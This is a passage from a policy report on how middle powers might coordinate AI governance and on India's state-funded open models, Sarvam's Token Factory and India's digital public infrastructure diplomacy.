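If inspectors found a breach, the UN would have few ways to respond. General Assembly resolutions on such matters are recommendations. The Security Council can impose binding measures, but any of its five permanent members, which include the United States and Russia, can veto them. According to Xinhua, Russia's deputy ambassador told the September meeting that states should set controls on AI at the national level and that any dialogue should rest on consensus.

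The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, is a common model for an AI institution. Its inspectors work under agreements with states and refer breaches to the Security Council. If an AI agency on the same pattern found that an American company had trained a forbidden model, the United States could veto the Council's response.

Guterres wants a multilateral framework for managing AI risk with independent oversight. But his term as UN secretary-general expires at the end of 2026, and the experts at Brookings saw the change of leadership as another uncertainty. One of them thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions, like the conductor of an orchestra. This would be useful because many of those institutions overlap, but they could ignore the UN's attempts to coordinate them.

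### What middle powers want

Even if the United States and China were willing to negotiate, middle powers might not agree on what to ask for. At the Global Dialogue, the EU, Australia and Uruguay called for AI grounded in international human rights law. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements by Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, a bloc that speaks for most developing countries. The divide doesn't follow wealth, since Japan is on one side and Uruguay on the other.

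Access to AI drew more agreement. According to EJIL: Talk!, this theme is the most likely to bring real commitments because it fits the UN's work on development. Brookings reports that in consultations before the Dialogue, governments ranked building their own capacity first, while nearly every other participant group ranked safety first.

Open models suit the governments' priority of getting access to AI. Song Haitao, a member of the UN panel who heads an AI research institute in Shanghai, told the Dialogue that open-source AI lets countries in the Global South build systems that fit local needs. A coalition for open models could therefore attract many members, but most would join to get AI. It would be hard to turn such a coalition into one that restrains developers, especially if the restraints included withholding open weights.

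Some governments want restraint in AI development but also want to build frontier models. Emmanuel Macron told the UN General Assembly that every region should have its own computing power, language models and ability to audit the systems it uses. He also said that a race to build frontier models was under way and that France intended to take part. A limit on frontier training would constrain France little now, but would constrain it more if Mistral, the French developer, caught up with the leading companies.

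Other states keep several options open. Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica, became a founding member of WAICO three weeks later, and signed the September call two months after that. Its president told the Shanghai conference that WAICO could become a leading international institution. Joining several initiatives is sensible for a country between larger powers, since each membership brings contacts and perhaps investment. It also means a long list of signatures can overstate how many governments would stand by a common position under pressure. Only five of the original twenty signatories of the September call (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway) signed the Paris Declaration seven weeks later.

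### Why coalitions unravel

A coalition could break up even if its members share the same goals. Suppose some middle powers agree to negotiate with American AI companies and the US government only as a group. If they all stay, each gets a benefit of 10. If only one leaves, it gets 12 because the US government rewards it with a private deal on access to frontier models, and the others get 0. If everyone leaves, a private deal no longer gives an advantage over the others, and each gets 4. The table shows what one member gets, using these illustrative numbers.

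| This member's choice | All the others stay | At least one other leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Stay | 10 | 0 |
| Leave | 12 | At least 4 |

If all the others stay, a government gets 12 by leaving and 10 by staying. If any of the others leaves, the government gets at least 4 by leaving and 0 by staying. A government that looks only at its own benefit will therefore leave, no matter what it expects the others to do. Since they all reason this way, they all leave, and each gets 4 when it could have had 10. With two members, this is the prisoner's dilemma of game theory.

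Repeated dealings between governments could change the outcome. A member that leaves gains 2 once but loses 6 in every later round if the coalition then collapses. Staying is worthwhile as long as the member values each round at least a quarter as much as the one before. This condition is easy to meet in most diplomacy but harder to meet in AI, because a government that expects the next two years to decide who gets ahead may care little about later rounds.

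Members would also have more reason to stay in the coalition if the private deal were less reliable. If the deal is worth 12 when it lasts and 0 when Washington withdraws access after the member has left, staying with a united coalition is better once the risk of withdrawal exceeds one in six. The June cut-off probably raised many governments' estimates of that risk. It also made them more anxious to secure access, and Brookings reports that many Pax Silica signatories are seeking reassurance about American frontier models. The cut-off may therefore have pushed some governments towards the coalition and others towards a private deal.

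A coalition can't use a shared open model to reward loyalty, because a member that leaves can still download it. But the model does help those without frontier access more than those who have it. The next table compares two such models to members-only contracts, like those in Brookings' plan for joint buying.

| Change | All stay | Leave alone | Left behind | Everyone leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
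| None | 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 |
| Modest open model | 11 | 12 | 5 | 6 |
| Open model close to the frontier | 13 | 12 | 9 | 9 |
| Members-only contracts | 13 | 12 | 0 | 4 |

With a modest open model, a member left behind gets 5 instead of nothing, but each member still does better by leaving, whatever the others do. Only an open model close to the frontier makes staying the better choice as long as the others stay, because exclusive access then offers little extra. In late 2026 the only open model in that range for most tasks came from Moonshot, so the coalition's unity would depend on a Chinese company's decision to keep publishing its models. If the coalition trained its own model, each member would also be tempted to let the others pay and then download the result.

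Members lose the benefits of the contracts if they leave, so the contracts also make staying the better choice as long as the others stay. But the contracts don't help a member if the others leave. With these payoffs, a government should stay only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that all the others will. Such a coalition needs a lot of trust before it starts, which is one argument for beginning with a few countries that already work together.

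The game leaves out that states can often belong to a coalition and have a private deal too. The Netherlands, for example, is in Pax Silica and signed both autumn statements. The coalition can hold as long as Washington tolerates this. It is at risk when a supplier makes its offer conditional on leaving the coalition, as the State Department's draft letter on "duplicative initiatives" might have done.

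### The autumn's attempts at coordination

In October 2026 a group of Canadian foreign-policy experts urged Canada and the EU to outline a Middle Power Charter at their summit in Montreal. They based the idea on the Atlantic Charter of 1941, in which Franklin Roosevelt and Winston Churchill set out principles for the post-war order. Under the proposed charter, democracies would defend their independence together and cooperate on essential technologies.

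*Middle Powers in the New Technology Order* (Tapscott, 2026) proposes adding an AI alliance to the charter. Each member would keep enough computing power, storage and skilled people at home to run its hospitals and banks in a crisis. Members would share research, large computers and common technical rules, so that a business could move from one trusted supplier to another without rebuilding its systems. They would also support open models together. Keeping a national base is a sensible answer to the coalition game, because a member abandoned by the others would still have some capacity of its own.

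Tapscott is more cautious about global rules. Middle powers "obviously cannot force American or Chinese laboratories to stop", he writes, and rich democracies should not write rules for everybody. He wants them to agree on principles, apply these to their own firms, and then use their economic weight to seek wider agreements. He also suggests that they license and inspect the most powerful systems. They could do this for systems sold in their markets, but he doesn't explain how they would inspect a model that an American company does not release.

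At the summit, on 30 October, Canada and the EU launched an Alliance for the Future and invited "a variable geometry of like-minded nations" to work with them on particular problems. *Canada and the European Union announce new Alliance for the Future* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026) lists more than twenty measures. Canada joined Europe's joint programme for high-performance computing, which gives its researchers and businesses access to JUPITER, one of the world's most powerful supercomputers. The two sides also concluded a digital trade agreement, and Canada is to become the EU's first associate member on terms they have yet to negotiate. In their joint statement, Canada and the European Union (2026) promise to work together on AI infrastructure, including cloud services, computing, data and models.

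These results go further than most declarations because they give Canadian researchers access to a supercomputer, JUPITER. That access will make it easier for Canadians to train and test models, but it gives neither party any authority over frontier developers. The results are therefore much closer to Tapscott's alliance than to his global rules.

Canada has been building a network of bilateral agreements. It already had an alliance with Germany, and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) records a further agreement from a ministerial visit to London on 13 October. Two governments can make such deals quickly, and neither can block the other's deals with a third. The deals may leave the partners with slightly different commitments to each country, which would need reconciling before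 they could form a common standard.

Chatham House argued in October for British leadership on AI governance. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, had already said he wanted to broker a global agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. In Britain's favour, its AI Security Institute has tested both American and Chinese models, the country hosted the first AI summit, and the G20 includes the United States, China, India and Brazil. But the G20 works by consensus, so Washington could block a binding text there as easily as at the UN. Britain also depends heavily on American AI and security cooperation. This makes it welcome in Washington, but governments that want to reduce their own dependence on the United States may doubt its leadership. Britain signed the Paris Declaration in November after staying out of the September call, which suggests it is more interested in shared testing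 than in a new international institution.

### A club with common standards

Many of these obstacles would matter less if a club of willing states adopted common standards and let others join later. The club could start without the United States signing on, and its members could enforce the standards through their own laws and purchasing. The most encouraging precedent is in banking. In 1974, central bankers from a handful of rich countries set up the Basel Committee, which writes standards on matters such as how much capital a bank must hold. The standards have no legal force of their own, but most countries with large banks have put them into domestic law.

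The comparison with the Basel Committee fails because the committee's founders supervised the world's biggest banks, whereas a club of middle powers would supervise no frontier developer. The Paris Declaration partly addresses this by having companies sign alongside governments. Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", which their own government would not promise on their behalf. But Google, Meta, Amazon and xAI did not sign, and neither did any Chinese developer. Because signing was voluntary, the companies that did sign can also change their minds when a test becomes inconvenient.

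A club could therefore realistically establish common tests and reports, but it is poorly suited to limiting what companies train. Incident reporting looks like the best place to start, because many of those involved already want it. At the Security Council, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN panel, called for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report one, and Altman made a similar request. The signatories of both autumn statements favour sharing such reports. The OECD has a classification of incidents that a club could adopt, and California and New York have begun to coordinate their own definitions. If members used the same form, a company could notify all of them of a serious accident with a single report. This would fill the gap that Schwab and colleagues found in many national laws.

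Open models have a modest but practical use in this kind of club because institutes can run the same test on identical model weights, see where their scores differ and correct their methods. The international network of testing institutes did this in its first joint exercise in 2024, using Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1. A middle power can take part if it has a team that can run the tests and computers to run them on, even if it has no model near the frontier.

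## The open models India has built

India has been paying for AI skills and computers since 2024 through the IndiaAI Mission, a government programme that subsidises Indian AI developers. The mission tests the second premise, that open models are close enough to the frontier to be an alternative, and the third, that building on them reduces dependence. India's own models give the second premise little support. Better evidence for it comes from Chinese models that India's best-known AI company now runs in India.

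### How the IndiaAI Mission works

The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024, with a budget of ₹10,372 crore over five years. The money covers computing, data sets, applications, training courses, finance for start-ups and safety work. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models* (2026) reports that 12 start-ups have won approval to build 20 models, some general-purpose and others small and designed for a single sector.

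Developers bid for support, and the government chooses among them. Much of the support is cheaper access to GPUs, the processors that train and run AI models. Pratyush Kumar, a co-founder of the Bengaluru start-up Sarvam, says about 20 start-ups have had a 40 per cent discount. The government pays the remaining 40 per cent to the cloud companies that own the GPUs, according to Kanchwala in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*.

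In return, the state gets models it can use but usually does not control. *Advancing Open Source AI in India* (Gupta, Jain and colleagues, 2026), a policy brief published jointly with the mission, notes that the mission confirmed in July 2025 that the large language model it was sponsoring would be open source. Indian ministries can therefore use it, but so can anyone else. The state also gets domestic suppliers for sensitive work. Officials told Business Standard in November that the government might ask critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely, and that it had asked defence bodies to consider using the mission's models.

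Gupta and colleagues recommend firmer conditions, with a minimum level of openness for all publicly funded AI that includes source code, weights, evaluation data and adequate documentation. They would also give priority for subsidised computing to projects that commit to openness. These recommendations suggest that India had no such general rule in February 2026.

The mission is tiny by the standards of the companies at the frontier. A crore is ten million, so ₹10,372 crore is about ₹104 billion, or $1.15 billion at 90 rupees to the dollar. Spread evenly over five years, that is $230 million a year. Fortune reported in October that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending in 2026:

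- $220 billion ÷ $230 million ≈ 950, so Amazon's yearly spending is about 950 times the mission's.
- 8,760 hours in a year ÷ 950 ≈ 9, so Amazon spends the mission's yearly budget in about nine hours.

At that rate, Amazon would spend the mission's whole five-year budget in less than two days. The comparison is a little unfair, since Amazon's figure includes more than AI and the mission's discounts also bring in private money. But even with any plausible correction, the budget would be too small to compete at the frontier.

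### Sarvam's two models

Sarvam launched its two main models at the New Delhi summit on 18 February 2026, according to *Sarvam AI launches 30B and 105B open-source models* (Padmanabhan, 2026). Both use a "mixture of experts" design, in which only a small part of the network processes each token (a word or fragment of a word).

| | Sarvam 30B | Sarvam 105B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters in total | 32 billion | 106 billion |
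| Parameters active for each token | About 2.4 billion | About 10 billion |
| Pre-training data | 16 trillion tokens | 12 trillion tokens |
| Main languages | English and the ten most-spoken Indian languages | The same |
| Licence | Apache 2.0 | Apache 2.0 |
| Intelligence Index, April 2026 | 12 | 18 |

The Apache licence lets anyone use, change and sell the models. In the G7 typology they are open-weight models under an open-source licence, though Sarvam calls them open source. Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes the kinds of text in the training data, such as code, web pages and synthetic examples, but an outsider would need much more detail to rebuild the models.

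Sarvam trained both from scratch in India. Business Today (2026) reports that the company used 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips, which the mission provided through the Indian cloud company Yotta, and had a core team of only about 15 people. This supports the argument that a country can learn to train models by training a modest one. With such a small team, though, India could lose much of this experience if a few people took jobs abroad.

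By a common rule of thumb, pre-training takes six operations per active parameter per token. For Sarvam 105B, with 10 billion active parameters and 12 trillion training tokens, that is about 7 × 10²³ operations. The EU's threshold for systemic risk is about 14 times higher, and California's threshold for a frontier model is about 140 times higher. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second per chip, Sarvam's cluster could do this run in about five days, though real runs are less efficient and need many experiments first. At the same rate, it would take almost two years to reach California's threshold.

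### How good they are

Sarvam's published results suggest that its larger model is about as good as other open models of its size. On a test of completing long tasks with tools, it scored 68.3, ahead of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b at 65.8 and the Chinese GLM-4.5-Air at 53.2. It did worse on a test of repairing real software, scoring 45.0 against 50.6 for gpt-oss-120b and 57.6 for GLM-4.5-Air.

The independent scores are lower. Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B* (2026) gave Sarvam 105B 18 points, GLM-4.5-Air 23 and gpt-oss-120b 33. Sarvam's best model therefore launched 15 points behind gpt-oss-120b, a free American model of similar size that OpenAI had released six months earlier, in August 2025. These scores come from an earlier version of the index than the November scores for Kimi K3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 4, so the two sets are not directly comparable.

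The choice of tests explains much of the difference. Artificial Analysis also found Sarvam 105B relatively good at some tasks involving tools. But the model completed only 1.5 per cent of a set of hard tasks in a computer terminal, while GLM-4.5-Air completed 20.5 per cent. It scored minus 60 on a test of factual knowledge that penalises wrong answers, because it usually guessed when it lacked the answer. A ministry could still use such a model to answer questions about benefits, but the model would need to look up the rules each time.

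One official told Business Standard that some Indian models had reached up to 80 per cent of the capacity of leading frontier models. That may be true on particular tests, but it is hard to believe as a general description. Sarvam 105B had little more than half the index score of gpt-oss-120b, which was itself well short of the frontier.

Their performance in Indian languages is the best reason to choose Sarvam's models. To test it, the company wrote 110 prompts in English and translated them into all 22 scheduled languages, those listed in India's constitution. It wrote each translation in both the language's own script and the Latin letters that many Indians use for messages, for a total of 4,840 prompts. Google's Gemini 3 compared Sarvam's answers with other models' on fluency, script, usefulness and length. Sarvam 105B won about 90 per cent of the comparisons.

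This is good evidence that the model writes Indian languages well, but the test has weaknesses. Prompts translated from English may not reflect what people in Odisha or Manipur ask. An AI judge may also miss unnatural phrasing in languages it handles poorly. Although the aim was to show what a sovereign model can do, Sarvam needed two closed American models to run the test, with Gemini as the judge and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 writing the reference answers. Sarvam did publish the prompts, so native speakers can repeat the comparison themselves.

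On 22 November Sarvam released new weights for the larger model as Sarvam-105B-1711. In the company's tests, it averaged 73.9 on eight benchmarks for conversational agents, almost level with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite at 74.0 and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna at 66.3, according to Kanchwala. Flash-Lite is one of Google's cheap, fast models, and Sarvam puts its own model in the same class. Sarvam has therefore caught up with American products for jobs like answering customers' calls, but it is still far from matching Claude Opus 5.5.

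The upgrade is also easy to run. A compressed version takes up 65 gigabytes and fits on one Nvidia card with 96 gigabytes of memory, whereas Kimi K3.1 Pro would need at least 15 such cards. A district hospital could buy the card and keep its patients' records in the building. Such an institution may reduce its dependence more by running a small model on its own hardware than by renting a stronger one.

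### BharatGen, Chariot and the rest

BharatGen is a consortium of public universities and institutes, including IIT Bombay and IIT Madras. It received ₹989 crore, almost a tenth of the mission's total budget, making it the largest beneficiary of the third funding round. At the February summit it launched Param2, a multilingual model with 17 billion parameters. BharatGen has also built models for speech and for reading documents, and released weights through AI Kosh, the mission's website for data sets and models. It is the Indian partner in Project Tapestry, the attempt to train shared models across several countries.

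The mission's newest models come from Chariot Artificial Intelligence, one of the first four teams it selected. On 26 November the ministry launched Chariot-1, which consists of a language model and a text-to-speech model, both trained from scratch. IANS's *Govt launches indigenous Chariot-1 AI foundation models under IndiaAI Mission* (2026) describes two methods that may be more useful to others than the models.

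IndicShift is an open-source system for splitting text into tokens, the units that models process. Indian languages use many scripts, and most models break words in these scripts into more tokens than English words. Since companies charge by the token, a question in Hindi can cost more than the same question in English. Treating each script separately also obscures which letters represent the same sound. IndicShift maps 1,012 characters from 12 scripts onto 350 shared letters, and it needs up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than OpenAI's system. Chariot also reports that models trained this way do 5 to 8 per cent better in Indian languages with the same amount of computation.

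Chariot's other method, nested training, produces three model sizes in one process, 62 per cent faster than training them separately. The largest can run in a data centre and the smallest on a phone. Cheaper training is particularly valuable to a programme with so little money. IANS does not report the language model's size, licence or test scores, so it is unclear how the model compares with Sarvam's or in what sense it is open.

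Other start-ups in the mission have released smaller or more specialised models, such as ZenteiQ's Dhir 2B and Dhir 5B. Avataar.ai's Varya, which makes and edits video, has 14 billion parameters. The company says Varya generates a video in 4 steps, while leading models need 50, according to The Pioneer's *India won’t be second to anybody in developing AI models* (2026).

Twelve developers are a lot for such a small budget. A single team with all the mission's money might have trained a considerably larger model, though still one far below the frontier. Spreading the money trains more engineers and produces tools for more purposes. This makes sense if India wants capable people and useful products, but less sense if it wants a rival to Kimi or Claude.

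### The trillion-parameter plan

At its first developer conference, in late July 2026, Sarvam announced a forthcoming model with more than a trillion parameters, trained from scratch in India and competitive in coding, cybersecurity and scientific research. Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that the company expected it within six months, or by the end of January 2027. In mid-November Sarvam was still promising the model "soon". S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at India's IT ministry, said on 25 November that the mission was continuing to support the work.

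The number of parameters is a weak guide to how good the model will be, since quality also depends on data and post-training. Suppose Sarvam's model uses 50 billion parameters for each token and is trained on 30 trillion tokens. By the same rule of thumb, pre-training would take 6 × 50 billion × 30 trillion, or 9 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about 12 times as much as Sarvam 105B needed, but a cluster of 4,096 H100s could do it in about two months, so the plan is feasible. However, the run would use less than a tenth of the compute in California's threshold, and India would still host no frontier developer.

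The government is not relying on the plan alone. On 25 June, while Anthropic's strongest models were still unavailable, Krishnan was in Washington asking for protection against abrupt cut-offs. *India Seeks US Assurance on AI Tech Access Reliability* (2026) reports that India wants to build models such as Claude into its digital infrastructure if access is dependable. The request suggests that the government does not consider open models an adequate substitute for every purpose.

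### Token Factory

On 16 November 2026 Sarvam opened Token Factory, a service that runs AI models on GPUs in India and charges customers by the token. Bordoloi (2026) reports in *Sarvam AI Offers Chinese Models* that six of the eight models were Chinese and one was Sarvam's own. The Chinese models included DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Kimi K3.1 Pro, GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen.

That same week, Sarvam's other co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, told a technology conference in Bengaluru that India risked becoming a "digital colony" if it kept renting foreign AI. According to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026), he compared this to the colonial cotton trade, saying that India now exports data and imports intelligence, as it once exported cotton and imported cloth.

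Many Indians were angry that Sarvam, the company most closely associated with the country's AI independence, was selling Chinese models. Some critics said it had strayed from its purpose. Bordoloi, who mostly defends the company, accepted the complaint that public money was in effect subsidising GPUs that hosted Chinese models. He also mentioned worries about data security.

The founders deny that public money paid for the service. In Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026), Raghavan says private investors funded all the chips Token Factory uses. The IT ministry accepted this. According to Webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026), Krishnan said on 25 November that the ministry had found no misuse of the mission's support, although he based this partly on what Sarvam had told the ministry.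 A subsidy can also help indirectly. Sarvam's reputation and its engineers' experience came partly from models trained on discounted GPUs, and both presumably help it sell other services.

Sarvam's commercial argument is that building models is expensive and selling tokens brings in money. The company says it already processes more than 450 billion tokens a day with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Sarvam AI's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017* lists standard prices of ₹14 per million input tokens and ₹55 per million output tokens. If customers paid the output price for every token, sales would come to about ₹25 million a day, or $100 million a year. The true figure must be much lower, because customers usually send far more text than they get back, and repeated input costs only ₹0.25 per million tokens. Such revenue would help pay for research but would not come close to funding a frontier model.

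Sarvam also argues that Token Factory keeps Indian data in India. Customers who use a DeepSeek model through it don't send their data to a Chinese company, as they would if they used DeepSeek's own service. Krishnan made the same point about the government, which uses open-weight models internally to keep data in the country.

Sarvam has always used foreign open models where they were better than what it could build, so selling Chinese models was also less of a break with its past than the reaction suggested. Its earlier chat model, Sarvam M, was adapted from Mistral Small, a French model. Its translation model, which covers all 22 scheduled languages, builds on Google's Gemma 3, according to Google DeepMind's *Sarvam AI built a translation model with Gemma 3*.

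Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, in *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?*, argue that India has backed a few selected champions without creating the industry around them. They think this problem is more important than the quarrel over one company, and that it explains the choices Sarvam made. Their argument seems fair, since a developer with plenty of customers for its own model would have less need to host other people's.

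Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B* lists the company's own model at ₹25 per million output tokens, less than half the price of DeepSeek's, yet customers use DeepSeek's on a huge scale. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 33 on the November index, accepts images, and can take in about eight times as much text at once as Sarvam's model. For many businesses, these advantages evidently justify the higher price. Companies are paying for open models in large volumes, which supports the second premise, but most of the credit belongs to Chinese developers.

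On the third premise, Token Factory removes some kinds of dependence and leaves others. Sarvam can't be cut off from the models it has already downloaded, and customers can change models fairly easily because the service accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI and many other companies. But the service will need new Chinese releases to stay competitive. Hosting a model in India also doesn't change its training in China, so its answers may still reflect Beijing's view of the disputed border between the two countries.

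### What other developers can build on

The mission and older public programmes also provide resources for people who don't train large models. AI Kosh offers data sets and models, including the weights of both Sarvam models. BHASHINI, which the government launched in 2022, provides Indian-language translation and speech tools that public services and companies can build into their products. A state government could use it to let farmers ask about crop insurance by voice, without hiring machine-learning specialists.

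These resources are close to what the Tony Blair Institute recommends, and they should stay useful longer than any particular model. A good set of recordings in Santali can train both this year's speech model and next year's. But the resources need maintenance, and Gupta and colleagues recommend long-term funding to maintain valuable open data sets, models and tools. They also want AI Kosh to meet minimum standards of quality and documentation. A developer who can't tell where a data set came from may be unable to use it in a product, even if it is free to download.

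Government purchasing rules are another obstacle. Officials often ask bidders for proof that they have already deployed a product at scale, which few small open-source teams can provide. Gupta and colleagues propose letting such teams prove themselves through pilots or audits instead. Without such a change, the state could fund open models while its own departments remain unable to buy services based on them.

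The Competition Commission of India's market study of AI found that 76 per cent of the start-ups it surveyed build on open-source technology, so a sudden loss of open tools would hurt the industry. But "open-source technology" includes ordinary software libraries as well as AI models, and a company that uses Qwen counts the same as one that uses Sarvam 105B. The survey is therefore better evidence that open technology is useful than that it makes India independent.

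### American chips and Emirati money

India depends on the United States most for hardware. Sarvam says it built a "full-stack" system, but according to Nvidia's *Sarvam Brings Sovereign AI to 1.4 Billion People*, Nvidia supplied the H100 chips, the network connecting them, data sets, and software for training and running models. If relations with Washington soured, Sarvam could still use the open data and software, but it might not be able to get new chips.

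More data centres alone will not solve this problem. Nvidia reports that the engineering company Larsen & Toubro plans gigawatt-scale "sovereign" AI facilities in India, beginning with 30 megawatts in Chennai and 40 in Mumbai. The land, buildings and operator are Indian, but the processors come from Nvidia.

A deal with the United Arab Emirates brings in another supplier. In February 2026 the Emirati state-owned company G42 agreed to build a supercomputer in India with an Emirati university and Cerebras, an American AI chipmaker. The two governments formalised the deal in May, when Narendra Modi visited Abu Dhabi. Joshi (2026) explains in *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* that Emirati money funds the supercomputer, which uses American chips, but Indian rules govern it and require its data to stay in India.

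The supercomputer's planned speed is 8 exaflops, or 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. An H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵, so the machine would be roughly twice as powerful as the cluster that trained Sarvam's models, if both figures refer to the same kind of arithmetic. At 40 per cent of its top speed, it would need about a year of continuous work to train a single model that reaches California's threshold. The machine would add substantially to Indian research but would not put India at the frontier.

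Joshi sees the deal as "managed interdependence", a middle way between self-sufficiency and reliance on one of the two leading powers. India would no longer depend only on Nvidia, and it gets a large computer without paying for it. But both chipmakers are American, so one decision in Washington could stop new deliveries from either. Although Indian law can keep the data in India, it can't guarantee the supply of spare parts.

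### Use outside India

So far there is little evidence that people outside India use Indian models. Sarvam opened an office in San Francisco in July, and anyone can download its weights from Hugging Face, but neither fact shows that it has foreign users. A developer abroad who needs a general-purpose open model can choose a stronger Chinese or American one for free.

The languages India shares with other countries offer a better opportunity. Bengali is the main language of Bangladesh, Tamil is an official language of Sri Lanka and Singapore, and millions of people speak Punjabi and Urdu in Pakistan and Nepali in Nepal. All five are scheduled languages in India. A hospital in Dhaka might prefer a small model that writes good Bengali to a stronger one that writes it awkwardly. The licence on Sarvam's models already allows such use, but a government in Dhaka or Islamabad may be as reluctant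 to rely on an Indian model as many Indians are to rely on a Chinese one.

Other countries may find India's methods easier to adopt than its models. A developer in Ethiopia or Cambodia could adapt the idea behind IndicShift or repeat Sarvam's language test without running any Indian model. If other countries adopted such a test, India would have some say over what counts as a good model for languages that American and Chinese developers tend to neglect.

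## India's diplomacy on AI and openness

Few people outside India use its AI models, but several governments run public services on Indian software or on systems modelled on India's. Indian officials cite these systems when they argue that the country should help write the rules for AI. The systems are therefore a good early test of the fourth premise, that states that build and share open technology gain a say over its rules.

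### The precedent of digital public infrastructure

India uses the term digital public infrastructure for shared systems, such as those for identification and payment, that public bodies and companies can build their own services on. The NDTV opinion piece *India's AI impact goes beyond the US-China binary* describes these systems as the centre of India's offer of a "third way" to countries that want modern digital services without being tied to one vendor or one great power.

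| System | What it does | Who runs it | Use abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aadhaar | Gives residents a 12-digit number linked to their fingerprints, iris scans and photograph | The Indian government | Other countries have borrowed the idea |
| Unified Payments Interface (UPI) | Moves money instantly between accounts at different banks, using any approved app | A company owned by banks | Some shops in Singapore, France and the United Arab Emirates accept it. Namibia and Peru have engaged its operator to help build similar systems. |
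| Modular Open Source Identity Platform (MOSIP) | Provides free software for building a national identity system | A technology institute in Bengaluru, with charitable funding | Morocco, the Philippines, Ethiopia, Sri Lanka and Togo are among the countries that have adopted it |

Only MOSIP is open source in the usual sense. UPI is open in that any approved bank or app can connect to it. The government has not published Aadhaar's software for others to reuse.

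India has gained influence over the terms governments use in digital policy, but through endorsements that don't oblige them to act. During India's G20 presidency in 2023, the group welcomed a voluntary framework for digital public infrastructure, and the UN's Global Digital Compact took up the idea a year later. The Mainstream's *BRICS outlines major digital strategy focused on AI, cybersecurity and connectivity* reports that ministers from BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia, also backed digital public infrastructure in 2026.

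MOSIP has had a more practical effect on companies. It publishes a specification for connecting fingerprint and iris scanners to its software, along with tools for checking that a device complies. Manufacturers that want to sell scanners to countries using MOSIP have good reason to follow the specification. This is the best Indian example of the process the Tony Blair Institute hopes for in AI, where others adopt a middle power's open tool and suppliers adjust to it. But the influence belongs mainly to MOSIP's engineers in Bengaluru, and it covers scanners rather than what governments may do with the data.

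Countries that adopt India's software still write their own privacy laws and choose their own allies. Ethiopia built its national identity system on MOSIP, then became a founding member of WAICO, the Chinese-led organisation that India has not joined. India may have earned goodwill in Ethiopia by sharing the software, but Ethiopia did not align with India's position on AI.

UPI also shows how foreign companies can benefit most from an open system. It handles more than 20 billion payments a month, but over 80 per cent of them go through two apps, Google Pay and PhonePe, which Walmart mostly owns. In 2020 UPI's operator announced a 30 per cent cap on any app's share of payments, then repeatedly postponed it. American companies won most of the users even though India kept control of the payment network and its rules. Something similar could happen if India paid for open models and foreign firms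 built the popular services on top of them.

Another weakness of the comparison with AI is that open models lose their appeal much sooner than identity platforms. An identity platform can work for many years with ordinary maintenance, so adopters have a lasting reason to stay in touch with the people who run it. Users of an open model can replace it with a better one from another country.

### What the Delhi Declaration says

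Mittal notes that India's government has favoured open-source software for decades, especially in public purchasing. At the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, the government had a chance to write that preference into an international text.

The New Delhi Declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), has one sentence on open-source AI. It says that "open-source AI applications and other accessible AI approaches, where appropriate", can help AI systems spread and adapt across sectors. Because the sentence mentions applications but not models or weights, a free app that relies on a closed model might qualify. The sentence also leaves each government to decide what is appropriate.

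The rest of the declaration asks equally little of its endorsers. It describes several projects:

- a Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI, about access to basic AI resources
- a Global AI Impact Commons, where countries can find successful uses of AI to copy
- a Trusted AI Commons, a shared collection of tools, benchmarks and good practice
- a network of institutions that use AI in science

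The endorsers mostly "take note of" or "recognize" these projects. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the text, and "safety" and "risk" do not appear. The endorsers come closest to a promise when they "remain committed" to their shared aspirations. The text gives no budget, deadline or way to check progress.

The sentence on open source already appeared word for word in a draft circulated in Brussels on 10 February (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026), so the summit's debates did not affect it.

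The Trusted AI Commons is the most promising part for a coalition built on open models. According to Mittal, speakers at the summit broadly agreed that countries need open-source tools for evaluating AI, so that each doesn't have to spend scarce money building its own. Existing tools don't adequately cover local contexts or languages with little digital text. Speakers also warned that a company can use an open tool to find a model's flaws and then keep them secret. A shared collection that included results as well as tools would help a health ministry in Nairobi or Dhaka choose a model, even if the ministry had no testers of its own.

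### Who endorsed it, and why rivals could

The published totals differ because countries kept joining. On 21 February India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, announced 88 endorsers, which Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026) breaks down into 86 countries and two international organisations. By 24 February Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). The undated list on the foreign ministry's website has 92 names: 90 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The extra country appears to be Colombia, which is missing from an earlier list of 89 in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026).

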